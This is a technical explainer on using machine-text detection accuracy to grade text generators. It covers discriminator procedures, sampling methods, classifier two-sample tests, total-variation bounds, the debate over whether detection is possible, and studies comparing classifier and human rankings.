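# Machine-text detection as a measure of generation quality: what low detection accuracy does and does not show

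## How a classifier is used to score a text generator

Machine-text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a computer program wrote a given text. It is best known as a way to find synthetic essays, reviews or news stories passed off as human, but researchers who build text generators also use it to grade them. They have the generator write a large batch of text, train a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) to separate that batch from human writing, and treat the classifier's mistakes as a sign of the generator's quality. If the best classifier they can train does no better than chance, they conclude that the generator writes as well as people do, though whether this follows depends on what "well" means.

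Most of these programs are language models, which assign a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Producing text also requires a sampling method, which is a rule for choosing each word from those probabilities. The model and the sampling method together make up a generator, so one model used with two sampling methods counts as two generators, and their scores can differ a good deal.

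### The procedure

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Discrepancy*, give the test as a numbered recipe, and most papers follow something close to it:

1. Draw a large number of texts from the generator.
2. Collect the same number of human texts, matched as closely as possible in genre and length.
3. Label every text "human" or "machine", mix them, and split them, typically into 80% for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training, and 10% for the final test.
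4. Train a classifier on the training portion. A common choice is BERT, a Google language model that analyses text and does not write it. Researchers start from the ready-made BERT and adjust its weights on the new task, which they call fine-tuning.
5. Run the trained classifier on the test portion, which played no part in training, and count the share of correct labels.

Discrimination accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Half the test texts are human-written, so guessing gives 50%, which is the best possible score for a generator.

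Suppose a researcher wants to grade a generator of hotel reviews. She collects 1,000 human reviews and draws 1,000 from the generator. She trains a classifier on 1,600 of them, uses 200 to decide when to stop training, and keeps 200 for the test, 100 of each kind. For each test review, the classifier estimates the probability that a machine wrote it, and she counts anything above 0.5 as a "machine" verdict. The classifier correctly labels 70 of the 100 machine reviews and 62 of the 100 human ones, which is 132 out of 200, or 66% accuracy. She would report that the generator's reviews are fairly hard to tell from human ones, but not indistinguishable from them.

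Accuracy depends on where the evaluator puts the cut-off. Suppose a classifier gives two machine texts the scores 0.45 and 0.40 and two human texts the scores 0.30 and 0.10. Both machine texts score higher than both human texts, so the classifier separates them perfectly. But with the cut-off at 0.5, it labels all four "human" and gets 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. AUROC (many papers write AUC) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text. It equals 1 in this example and 0.5 for a classifier that has learned nothing.

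### Sampling methods

Suppose that after "She poured herself a cup of" a model gives "tea" a probability of 50%, "coffee" 30% and "water" 10%, and spreads the last 10% over tens of thousands of other words. Unrestricted sampling picks each word in proportion to its probability, so about one draw in ten comes from that long tail. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of the incoherence in freely sampled text to the tail. The two standard remedies cut it off. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely words. With k = 2, only "tea" and "coffee" remain, with rescaled probabilities of 62.5% and 37.5%. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 that means "tea", "coffee" and "water", but after a vaguer opening the set might contain hundreds of words.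 Researchers can also lower the "temperature", which shifts probability from unlikely words to likely ones without removing any. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation as a whole instead of drawing words at random. In the paper's tests, it produced bland text that got stuck repeating the same phrase.

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, ran the procedure at scale on three of these methods. Their model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. For each method they paired 250,000 samples with 250,000 excerpts of web text and fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT. On excerpts of 192 tokens (words or pieces of words), each machine sample starting from a single word of human text, they got these results:

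| Sampling method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 88% | 0.99 |
| Nucleus (p = 0.96) | 81% | 0.89 |
| Unrestricted | 79% | 0.92 |

Unrestricted sampling is the hardest to detect by accuracy, but nucleus sampling is the hardest by AUROC. The likely reason is the cut-off used to compute accuracy. The classifier for unrestricted samples gave an average "machine" probability of only 38% on a test set that was half machine text, so a cut-off of 0.5 labeled many machine texts as human. Calibration alone can therefore produce a two-point accuracy gap between generators.

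The choice of human text matters at least as much. An earlier team reported an AUROC of 0.87 for a simple classifier based on how highly a language model ranks each word of a text. When Ippolito and colleagues rebuilt that classifier and tested it on their own data, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.56. They attribute the drop to the human texts, because the earlier team used children's books, scientific abstracts and newspaper articles, while they used the same kind of web page that GPT-2 had trained on. When the human texts differ in genre from the generated ones, a classifier can score well by recognising the genre.

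### Discriminators and detectors

The procedure calls for a new classifier, called a discriminator, for each generator. A detector is a ready-made tool that its makers trained or tuned on other text, and researchers apply it without modifying it for the new generator. Papers often report discriminator and detector results in the same terms, as if they were interchangeable.

A classifier trained on one kind of generated text may do badly on another, even when both come from the same model. Ippolito and colleagues' classifier for top-k text was right 90.1% of the time on top-k samples, but only 43.8% of the time on unrestricted samples from the same GPT-2 model, which is worse than guessing. Someone who used it as a ready-made detector would conclude that unrestricted GPT-2 text is indistinguishable from human writing. But a discriminator trained on unrestricted samples was right 81.7% of the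 time. A low score from a detector may therefore mean only that the generator differs from the ones the detector was designed for.

In *Human or Machine*, Cano and Bojar (2020) proposed a quality score based entirely on a detector. For each word in a text, the detector uses a fixed language model to compute the ratio of that word's probability to the probability of the most likely word in the same position. It averages these ratios across the text and labels the text "human" if the average falls below a threshold, which they expected to lie between 0.35 and 0.45. A generator's score is the share of its texts labelled "human". Cano and Bojar assume that machines favour likely words and people use more unlikely ones. But gibberish also consists of unlikely words, and they acknowledge that ungrammatical text can defeat the method. They planned to check the score against human judges but had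 not yet done so in 2020.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained language models to imitate the people who talk to chatbots. They measured "naturalness" by running 2,000 opening messages of 50 to 200 tokens through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and averaging its estimate of how likely each one was to be human-written. They wanted to know, among other things, whether their imitation users avoided the typical style of chatbots. A detector that recognises that style suits this question, but it cannot show that the messages match those of real users.

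A classifier trained on the pooled output of many generators is a discriminator for those generators and a detector, with the weakness just described, for a new one. Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) trained their classifiers this way in *Judge the Judges*, a study of generated product reviews, partly to score new generators without retraining.

### From the Turing test to adversarial training

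Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine passes for intelligent if a human questioner, exchanging typed messages with it and with a person, cannot tell which is which. The modern test of text generators descends from this proposal but uses a classifier instead of a human questioner.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues ran one of the earliest versions of this test on text in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015). Their models filled in the last fifth of sentences from novels. They built a set of 320,000 sentences, half intact and half with machine endings, and trained two classifiers on it, one that only counted words and one that read the sentence in order. They called the gap between 50% and the classifier's accuracy the "adversarial error"; the hotel-review generator's would be 16 points. With the stronger classifier, the error was 35.6 points for their new model and 38.9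 for a conventional language model, so both were easy to detect, at accuracies of about 86% and 89%. The conventional model did slightly better when a separate language model was used to estimate how probable each completed sentence was, because it often used stock endings such as "he said". Each such ending is plausible on its own, but a classifier comparing thousands of sentences can detect that they are too common.

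Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, used a discriminator to distinguish human email replies from those of a model trained in the same way as the one behind Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails. The discriminator was correct 62.5% of the time, partly because it exploited two weaknesses that people had already noticed. The model produced the wrong distribution of reply lengths and overused "Thank you".

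Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, pointed out that a bad classifier also produces accuracy near 50%, so one that labels at random would make any generator look perfect. They therefore tested their classifiers on cases with a known right answer. A sound classifier should get 50% when separating human dialogues from other human dialogues, and 100% when separating them from strings of random utterances. The classifier they went on to use was off by 19 percentage points on average.

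Li and colleagues also found that a generator's score can mislead. Their measure, "adversarial success", is one minus the classifier's accuracy (0.34 for the hotel reviews). Replies sampled from an ordinary dialogue model scored 0.372, ten times the 0.037 for beam search, even though many of the sampled replies were incoherent or irrelevant. They then trained another classifier to separate machine replies from human replies picked at random, without regard to the question. It was right 94% of the time for beam search and only 68% for sampling, so sampling had scored well largely because its output was haphazard.

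Li and colleagues went further and made the classifier part of training. They adapted the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced for images in 2014 and which had also inspired Bowman's test. In a GAN, a discriminator learns to separate real items from generated ones while a generator learns to produce items that the discriminator classifies as real. With images, the discriminator's error signal can pass directly back to the generator. This doesn't work with text, which consists of separate words, so Li and colleagues used the discriminator's "human" score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Training on that reward alone was unstable because once the discriminator became much better than the generator, the generator received only low scores and no indication of what a good reply would be. The team had to add ordinary training on human replies.

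A GAN's discriminator and the classifier in an evaluation have the same design but are trained differently. Cai and colleagues explain that a GAN trains its discriminator briefly in each round, while an evaluation classifier should be trained until its accuracy stops improving, which took them 50 to 100 passes through the data. They also note that adjusting the temperature of an ordinary language model was enough to beat GANs for text when researchers measured quality and variety together.

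Using a classifier avoids some problems with older automatic measures and human raters. The older measures count the words that a text shares with a reference answer, but two good replies to one email may share no words. Human raters are slow and expensive, and they could not be used for Smart Reply because the emails were private. A rater who reads one sentence at a time also cannot notice that a generator repeats itself across hundreds of thousands of sentences. A classifier needs only human text and some computing time, and anyone can rerun it. The field was already moving towards automatic evaluation. Cano and Bojar found that, at a leading conference on text generation, the share of papers with only automatic evaluation rose from 12% in 2014 to 30% in 2019, while the share with only human evaluation fell from 32% to 11%.

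### Current use: simulated users

The test is now also applied to simulated users, which are language models that play the customer or searcher so that developers can test an assistant without recruiting people. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) simulated people searching for information in conversation. Their starting model wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. None of the prompts they tried brought a discriminator's AUROC below 0.85. They then fine-tuned the simulator over four rounds, each time on the messages that a discriminator rated most human, and the AUROC fell to 0.45. This is adversarial training in a new setting, tested on only 82 conversation turns.

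The fine-tuned simulator also measured search quality more accurately. Where real users found little, a prompted simulator overstated search quality by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fine-tuned one by a statistically insignificant 0.014. But *SimEval-IR* (2026), which compared four simulators on two sets of search sessions, found a correlation of only 0.09 between the classifier score and how well a simulator's evaluations of search systems agreed with a trusted benchmark. The two results are compatible because in *AutoSim* too, the ranking of search systems was sound before any fine-tuning, and realism improved only the estimate of how well a system serves its users.

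### Three meanings of quality

When a paper says that low detection accuracy shows high quality, "quality" may mean closeness to the distribution of human text. A generator is close in this sense if it produces each kind of text about as often as people do, including dull and clumsy text. This is a property of its whole output, so it can't be judged from a single text. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with this kind of closeness. It compares 24 simulated users with real ones, using 5,000 conversations from each side and a separate classifier for each simulator. The classifiers worked on summaries of how the user behaved, not on the wording, and were right between 90.9% and 99.6% of the time. The simulators missed behaviors such as curt, businesslike messages and overdid gratitude and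 pleasantries.

Quality may also mean that people mistake the generated text for human writing. A reader judges one text or a pair at a time, so a generator could do well by writing the same convincing paragraph every time. For *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, four annotators looked at pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and picked the one they thought was real. They picked the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgements, close enough to 50% that chance could explain the difference.

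Finally, quality may mean that readers prefer the text, which can be tested without asking them to guess who wrote it. Li and colleagues showed judges two machine replies to the same message and had them choose the better one. Their adversarially trained model won 62% of the comparisons and lost 18%, with the rest tied. This result is consistent with the idea that harder-to-detect text is also better. But in work on simulated users, Naous and colleagues found that better assistants are worse at imitating users, because developers train assistants to be thorough, orderly and free of mistakes, and people typing to a chatbot are not. Kannan and Vinyals also acknowledged early on that they had no evidence that a model with lower discrimination accuracy would do better with human raters. They had noticed that sampled replies were harder for the discriminator to catch than beam-search replies,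 even though, in people's experience, the best replies usually required some search.

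## What a low accuracy means mathematically

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two batches of data come from the same source. Training a discriminator and counting its mistakes is a test of this kind. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) worked out its statistical properties in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* with image generators in mind, but the mathematics does not depend on the type of data.

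### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that is kept unless the data make it implausible. Here the null hypothesis is that the generator produces every possible text exactly as often as human writers do. Lopez-Paz and Oquab use discrimination accuracy as the test statistic, the number used to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "human" and "machine" are unrelated to the texts, so any classifier labels a new text correctly with probability 1/2.

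The number of correct verdicts on n test texts then behaves like the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. When n is large, the accuracy approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n), which is 3.5 percentage points for 200 test texts, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000.

The hotel-review discriminator of the previous section scored 66% on 200 test reviews. That is 4.5 standard deviations above 50%, and random guessing would score that high only about three times in a million, so the researcher can reject the null hypothesis. If the discriminator had scored 54%, she could not have rejected it, because random guessing gives 54% or more about one time in seven. But she would not have shown that the generator matches human writing either. Lopez-Paz and Oquab write of "accepting" the null hypothesis and explain in a footnote that they mean only failing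 to reject it. This distinction is easy to miss when a paper reports accuracy near 50% as a success.

They also calculate the test's power, the probability of exposing a difference that really exists. Suppose the classifier would be right on a share 1/2 + ε of an unlimited supply of test texts. With n test texts and the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

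where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A discriminator with a true accuracy of 54% will expose the generator only 30% of the time with 200 test texts, but 81% of the time with 1,000. The researcher would like both ε and n to be large, and the two compete for the same data, since a text set aside for testing can't help to train the classifier.

*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) proves that, for large samples, a test of this type keeps its stated rate of false alarms however poor the classifier is. A better classifier gives the test more power to detect a difference. A high accuracy is therefore evidence of a difference whichever classifier achieved it, but how much a low accuracy shows depends on how good the classifier is.

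Accuracy is also not the most sensitive statistic. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) compares it with the best possible test in a simple setting, two normal distributions with different means. As the samples grow, a test based on accuracy improves at the same rate as the best test but always has somewhat less power. This could matter when both the samples and the difference are small. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) replaces accuracy with a statistic based on how the classifier ranks the texts, much like AUROC, and proves that the resulting test is valid for a broad class of scoring rules. This avoids the cut-off problem in Ippolito and colleagues' experiment.

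### The best possible accuracy

How well could a perfect discriminator do? Suppose a program suggests replies to emails and only three replies are possible.

| Reply | Share of human replies | Share of machine replies | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks!" | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| "Sounds good." | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| "No, sorry." | 20% | 0% | 0% |

A discriminator that knows these shares is most accurate when it labels each reply with the source that produces it more often. It labels "Thanks!" as machine and "No, sorry." as human, and it guesses at random for "Sounds good." When half of the test replies are human, it is right 60% of the time.

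*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the general rule in the same way. For any text x, the best discriminator picks the source more likely to produce x, and it is wrong whenever x came from the other source. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, x therefore adds half the smaller of its two probabilities to the error. Summing over all possible texts gives the smallest achievable error, which is half the overlap between the two distributions. The overlap in the table is 50% + 30% + 0% = 80%, so the smallest achievable error is 40%.

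Total variation distance (TV) is one minus the overlap. It is also half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns, here (20% + 0% + 20%)/2 = 20%, or 0.2. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no text can come from both. So

best possible accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2.

The overlap belongs to the two sources, so no cleverer classifier can remove it.

Nobody can fill in such a table for real text, because the list of possible reviews has no practical end. A researcher has only the accuracy a of the discriminator she managed to train, and because a cannot exceed the best possible accuracy, all she learns is that

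TV ≥ 2a − 1.

For the hotel reviews, this gives a distance of at least 0.32. That figure is estimated from 200 texts, and allowing for sampling error at the 95% level reduces the lower bound to about 0.21. No accuracy, however low, sets an upper limit on the distance. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, makes this point about a proposal to measure how close students' writing is to AI output. A classifier's failure to beat 50% is evidence of a small distance only if one can argue that the classifier is close to the best possible.

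A discriminator can be less accurate than the best possible one. If it only counts words, it will miss contradictions, such as a character who dies and later answers the phone. A discriminator that could detect them may need more training examples than the researcher collected. A small test set also adds noise, which can raise or lower the measured accuracy. Li and colleagues guard against some of these problems with checks on cases where the answer is known.

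Most papers use accuracy to compare generators, but accuracy gives only a lower bound on each generator's distance from human text. If generator A scores 60% and generator B scores 70%, A's total variation (TV) distance from human text is at least 0.2 and B's is at least 0.4, but A's true distance could still be 0.9. To conclude that A is closer, one has to assume that the discriminator falls about equally short of the best possible accuracy for both generators. This assumption is empirical, and experiments with weaker and stronger discriminators bear on it. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes the favourable case, in which a test based on a nearly optimal classifier can detect differences of every kind because TV is zero only for identical distributions.

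### What the best accuracy rewards

A perfect discriminator's score would measure distance from the human distribution, which is one of the three meanings of quality in the previous section. Simple hypothetical generators show how much this can differ from the other two.

Suppose a generator's output matches human text perfectly 95% of the time and is gibberish the other 5%. The best discriminator labels gibberish "machine" and everything else "human". It classifies every human text and 5% of the machine texts correctly, so its accuracy is 52.5% when the test set has equal numbers of each. With 1,000 test texts, the standard deviation of the accuracy is 1.6 points, and the accuracy must reach 52.6% to be significant at the 5% level. The expected accuracy is just below that threshold, so the test misses the flaw slightly more than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about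 2,500 test texts.

The problem would still be obvious from the discriminator's individual verdicts. About 25 of the 500 machine texts in the test set would be gibberish, and the discriminator would label only those 25 "machine". If the null hypothesis were true, each flagged text would be as likely to be human as machine, so flagging 25 machine texts and no human ones would be like throwing 25 heads in a row. Overall accuracy hides this evidence because it averages those 25 verdicts with 975 uninformative ones.

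Suppose people write in ten registers, such as legal, chatty and poetic, and use each equally often. A second generator writes very well, but only in one of them. The best discriminator labels every text in that register "machine" and all the others "human". It correctly labels all the machine texts and nine tenths of the human ones, so its accuracy is 95% on an equal mix of the two.

Judged by detection accuracy, the generator that sometimes produces gibberish is almost perfect and the one-register generator is very poor. Readers who judge one text at a time would rank them the other way, because they would find nothing wrong with the one-register generator and would object to one text in twenty from the other. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) defines the ideal score as twice the error of the optimal discriminator, which equals the overlap,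 so the first generator scores 0.95 and the second 0.10. The paper's justification is that human ratings capture the quality of individual sentences but not their diversity. Diversity matters for story-writing or conversation, but a hotel that wants every complaint answered in the same polite register has no reason to penalize a lack of it.

One of the two generators produces text that people wouldn't write, while the other leaves out some of what people do write. A single number can't distinguish these failures. *MAUVE* (2021) proposes a score based on a curve of trade-offs between the two kinds of error, but that score is also a single number.

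A third generator only returns human texts from a large store. A discriminator trained in the usual way will score 50%, the perfect result for the generator, because every machine text is human writing. But someone with a copy of the store could identify nearly all of the output, because people rarely write the same review twice word for word. The distance between the distributions is therefore close to 1, and the discriminator misses the difference because it has no access to the store. This is about the worst case the one-sided bound allows.

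Lopez-Paz and Oquab credit the statistician Arthur Gretton with noticing that repeated texts can expose a generator that only reproduces stored ones. In a large enough sample, some texts will appear more than once, which would not happen in a fresh collection of human writing. If the store holds a million reviews, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 40% chance of containing a repeat, whereas a sample of 100,000 will contain thousands.

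### Accuracy has no direction

Total variation distance stays the same when the two distributions are swapped, so it measures how much human and machine text differ but not which is better.

Suppose nine in ten of the descriptions hotels write for themselves are clumsy and one in ten is excellent. A generator that always writes excellent descriptions overlaps with human writing by 10%, so the best discriminator tells the two apart with 95% accuracy. A generator that always writes clumsy descriptions overlaps by 90%, which lowers the accuracy to 55%. The accuracy is also 55% for a generator that writes clumsy descriptions nine times out of ten and gibberish the tenth time. A ranking by detection accuracy would therefore put the excellent generator last. Text that is better than typical human writing counts against a generator as much as text that is worse. This matters in practice because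 people in some reader studies prefer machine text.

A high accuracy also doesn't show that a text differs from human writing in any way a reader would notice. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran their test on the pixels of generated photographs, it separated real from generated images almost perfectly for every generator, however good the pictures looked. The generators had left a checkerboard-like pattern in the images, and a mark that appears on every generated item and no real one is enough to bring the distance to 1. A text generator that wrote flawlessly but put two spaces after every full stop would be just as easy to detect if human writers always put one.

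Their remedy was to give the classifier only the features that another network, trained on ordinary photographs, extracts from each picture, so that it would judge how natural the images looked. A researcher who cares about what readers perceive may likewise prefer to restrict the classifier, even though it will miss some real differences. A low score then shows closeness only in the respects the classifier can detect, and the researcher has to say which ones those are.

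### How evidence accumulates

Accuracy also depends on how much text the discriminator is given. Suppose a stylistic marker, say a list of exactly three adjectives, appears in 10% of human sentences and 20% of machine sentences, and there is no other difference. Given one sentence, the best discriminator labels it "machine" if the marker is present and "human" otherwise. It is right for 20% of machine sentences and 90% of human ones, or 55% on average.

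A text of fifty independent sentences contains about 5 markers if a person wrote it and about 10 if the machine did. The best rule is to label a text "machine" if it has 8 or more markers. This rule correctly labels 88% of the human texts and 81% of the machine texts, an average of about 84%.

| Independent sentences per text | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 50 | 84% |
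| 100 | 92% |

The generator is the same in every row. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the texts, and comparing generators tested at different lengths is of little use.

A larger test set gives stronger evidence that a generator's text differs from human text, but it does not make any one text easier to classify. If a discriminator sees single sentences and is right 55% of the time, its score is 3.2 standard deviations above chance on a test set of 1,000 sentences and 10 standard deviations above on a test set of 10,000. The difference from human text is statistically significant in both cases, but the discriminator still misclassifies 45% of the sentences. The test in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* compares the score with 1/2 plus a margin, so that a large sample does not turn a trivial difference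 into a failure.

The table assumes that sentences are independent, but real sentences are not. At the other extreme, suppose the marker is a habit of the whole text, so either every sentence has it or none does. Fifty sentences then give no more information than one, and the best accuracy stays at 55%. As Schnell points out, extra text can't make the best classifier worse, but the error need not approach zero as the text grows.

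Dependence between texts can also help the discriminator. Imagine that half of all writers use British spelling and half American, and that each sticks to one. A generator picks a spelling at random for each new text and is otherwise perfect. A discriminator that sees one text at a time scores 50%, because each generated text is indistinguishable from the pool of human writing. But ten texts by one person always agree in spelling, while ten texts by the generator agree only one time in 512, so a discriminator that sees ten texts from one source at a time can be right 99.9% of the time. Garland shows more generally that a generator's distance from a pool of writers is never greater than its average distance from the individual writers and can be much smaller, so a generator can match the pool without matching any one writer.

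*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) derives how fast detection errors shrink as texts get longer, assuming that words are independent. If the share of human texts wrongly flagged is held fixed, the chance that a machine text of n words passes as human falls roughly as exp(−nD). D is the model's cross-entropy, its average surprise per word at human text, minus the lowest average surprise that any model could achieve. If D is 0.01, every further 100 words cut the chance by a factor of about 2.7. A model that predicts human text better is thus harder to detect. The paper treats this as a match between quality and indistinguishability, which holds because it measures quality by prediction of human text. The result does not show whether readers like what the model writes.

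An evaluator with access to the model's own probabilities can test whether a long text is typical of the model. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that when a model writes a long text, the text's average surprisal (the negative log of the probability the model gave each word) approaches the average entropy of the model's word choices. Nearly all long outputs therefore fall within a "typical set", which is a vanishingly small fraction of all grammatical texts. A long text outside the set almost certainly did not come from the model, but a text inside it probably did only if human writing rarely falls there, which the set's small size does not establish. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) offers a test whose false positive and false negative rates shrink exponentially with text length, provided that the suspect model is known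 and the alternative source is distinguishable from it.

### The dispute over whether detection is possible

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used total variation distance to argue that detection will become unreliable. For any classifier and any cut-off, the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If it flags 1% of human texts and TV is 0.3, it can catch at most 31% of machine texts. Adding this limit up over all cut-offs gives a ceiling on AUROC:

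AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.68. At a distance of 0.5, it can be at most 0.875. A plagiarism check that catches 90% of machine-written essays while accusing no more than 1% of honest students requires a distance of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any human distribution, some generator reaches the ceiling. Their construction combines the faults of the gibberish generator and the one-register generator. A share TV of its output is text that people never write, and it never produces an equal share of what people do write. Other generators at the same distance are harder to detect. The gibberish generator has a distance of 0.05, which puts the ceiling at 0.549, but the best AUROC against it is 0.525. In general, the best AUROC lies between the best accuracy, 1/2 + TV/2,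 and the ceiling.

The bound is a theorem, but the claim that detection will get harder also depends on the assumption that better models have a smaller distance from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues call this assumption intuitive but concede that it is difficult to analyse precisely, because nobody can estimate the distance well from samples. They supported it with small-scale calculations, one on artificial three-word sequences and one on GPT-2 output after merging the vocabulary into five classes. Merging words can only hide differences, so even a perfect calculation on the merged text would give only a lower limit on the real distance. The assumption is also about models that imitate human text, whereas developers now train most public models to please users as well.

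Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the ceiling applies to one sample at a time. In their example, an investigator who suspects that a Twitter account belongs to a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. The distance between hundreds of human posts and hundreds of machine posts is much larger than the distance between single posts. If the samples are independent and the two distributions are not identical, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples are added. They estimate that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² samples, where δ is the distance for one sample. At a distance of 0.1, where the ceiling for a single sample is about 0.6, that is on the order of a hundred samples.

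This estimate fits diffuse differences such as the stylistic marker, for which 100 sentences gave 92% accuracy, but some flaws can be detected with far fewer samples. The gibberish generator has a distance of 0.05, so 1/δ² is 400, but a sample of 59 of its texts will include at least one piece of gibberish 95% of the time. The number of samples needed depends on the kind of difference as well as its size.

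Sadasivan and colleagues answered that the samples have to be independent, and that sentences in one document are not. A teacher also can't ask a student to write several essays for one assignment to get more samples. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent sentences, in which the number of samples required is still finite but grows with the size of each group of related sentences and with how strongly they depend on one another.

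The two sides disagree more about how much evidence an investigator will have than about mathematics. Sadasivan and colleagues describe the position of someone with one short essay. Someone grading a generator is in the other position, because she can draw many independent samples. But if her discriminator still classifies them one at a time, its accuracy will measure how hard single texts are to classify, and she may miss a difference that would be plain from a hundred texts together.

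*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the AUROC ceiling to long texts made up of several passages. If δ is the distance for a single unit of text, the ceiling becomes 1 − (1 − δ)^(2m)/2, where m grows with length, so the ceiling approaches 1 as the text gets longer. Even the best possible detector may not reach it. For fifty sentences with the stylistic marker, the same reasoning would allow an almost perfect score, but the best possible accuracy is 84%.

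### Discriminators with limited computing power

All of these results concern a perfect classifier, which can be the wrong standard. Computers calculate "random" numbers from a short starting value, the seed, so a generator with a given prompt can produce only as many different texts as there are seeds. A human writer is extremely unlikely to produce one of them by accident, so the total variation distance between human text and any computer-generated text is almost 1. Critics of Sadasivan and colleagues' bound argued that it therefore places almost no limit on detection.

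Sadasivan and colleagues accept that a perfect detector exists in theory but argue that nobody could run it, because recognising the output of a good pseudorandom number generator without the seed would take an infeasible amount of computing. They define a computational total variation distance, the largest difference that any reasonably fast classifier can exploit. Their upper limit on AUROC also holds for this distance, and using pseudorandom instead of truly random numbers changes that limit by a negligible amount. This distance seems more suitable for judging a discriminator's score, since every discriminator is a program of limited size and speed.

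Developers train a base model by minimising its loss, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the actual next tokens in the training text. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that this is enough to prevent any discriminator that is below a chosen size and examines k tokens at a time from reliably distinguishing the model's text from the training text. The model size needed grows only in proportion to the discriminator's size and as a power of k, and does not depend on the document's length.

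The proof uses a successful discriminator to improve the model. Suppose a discriminator flags machine continuations more often than human ones, by a margin α. Adjusting the model to produce the flagged continuations slightly less often then lowers its loss by at least α²/(4k) per token, and the adjusted model is only a little larger than the original. So if training a slightly larger model hardly reduces the loss, no such discriminator can exist. Cao and Vempala show that, with a probability of at least 90%, a developer needs to train only two sizes of model to reach this point.

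A discriminator that is right 55% of the time on stretches of 50 tokens has a margin of 0.1, which guarantees a reduction in loss of only 0.00005 per token. A developer could easily miss an improvement this small in the training figures, so a model that looks fully trained may still be detectable.

The theorem also has conditions that are not met in practice. It covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one used in today's large models, and it assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each model size, which no one can guarantee. It applies only to text sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities, which excludes top-k and nucleus sampling. Even where the theorem holds, the model becomes indistinguishable from its training data, whatever the quality of that data. If a base model trained on ordinary web pages brings its discriminators down to 50% accuracy,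 it has learned to write like those pages, including the badly written ones.

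## Studies that rank many generators by machine and human judges

Discrimination accuracy measures how far generated text is from human text, but people may not rank generators in the same order. To check, researchers score the same generators with classifiers and with people and compare the two rankings, usually using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

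### Twelve generators of product reviews

Gârbacea and colleagues trained eleven generators on the same set of Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films. Most were built on the LSTM, the standard type of neural network for text before transformers. One ordinary LSTM counted as three generators because the team sampled from it at temperatures of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5. Another was trained partly on its own output, a method called "scheduled sampling". Three generators wrote reviews for a given product, and four came from research on GANs. The team added a twelfth generator, a large Google language model trained mainly on news, as a check, because a sensible judge should not rank it above generators trained on reviews.

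The team trained seven discriminators, of which three were neural networks and four were simpler classifiers that used words and short phrases. They trained each one on the pooled output of all twelve generators, mixed with human reviews.

For the human ranking, the team drew 150 reviews from each generator and added 1,800 human-written ones, making 3,600. They hired 900 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 20 reviews each, half of them machine-written. Every review received five votes. Single votes were right 66.6% of the time and majority votes 72.6%. The majority recognised 88% of the human reviews but only 57% of the machine ones. The best discriminator was right on 77.6% of a larger test set.

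A generator's score in this study is the share of its reviews that a judge labels "machine", and a lower share is better. This differs from discrimination accuracy because it leaves out the human reviews. The LSTM-based discriminator flagged 41% of the reviews from the generator MLE SeqGAN and 20% of the human reviews. Its accuracy on an equal mix of the two would therefore be about 61%, which is better than guessing even though it caught fewer than half of the machine reviews. Both measures rank the generators in the same order.

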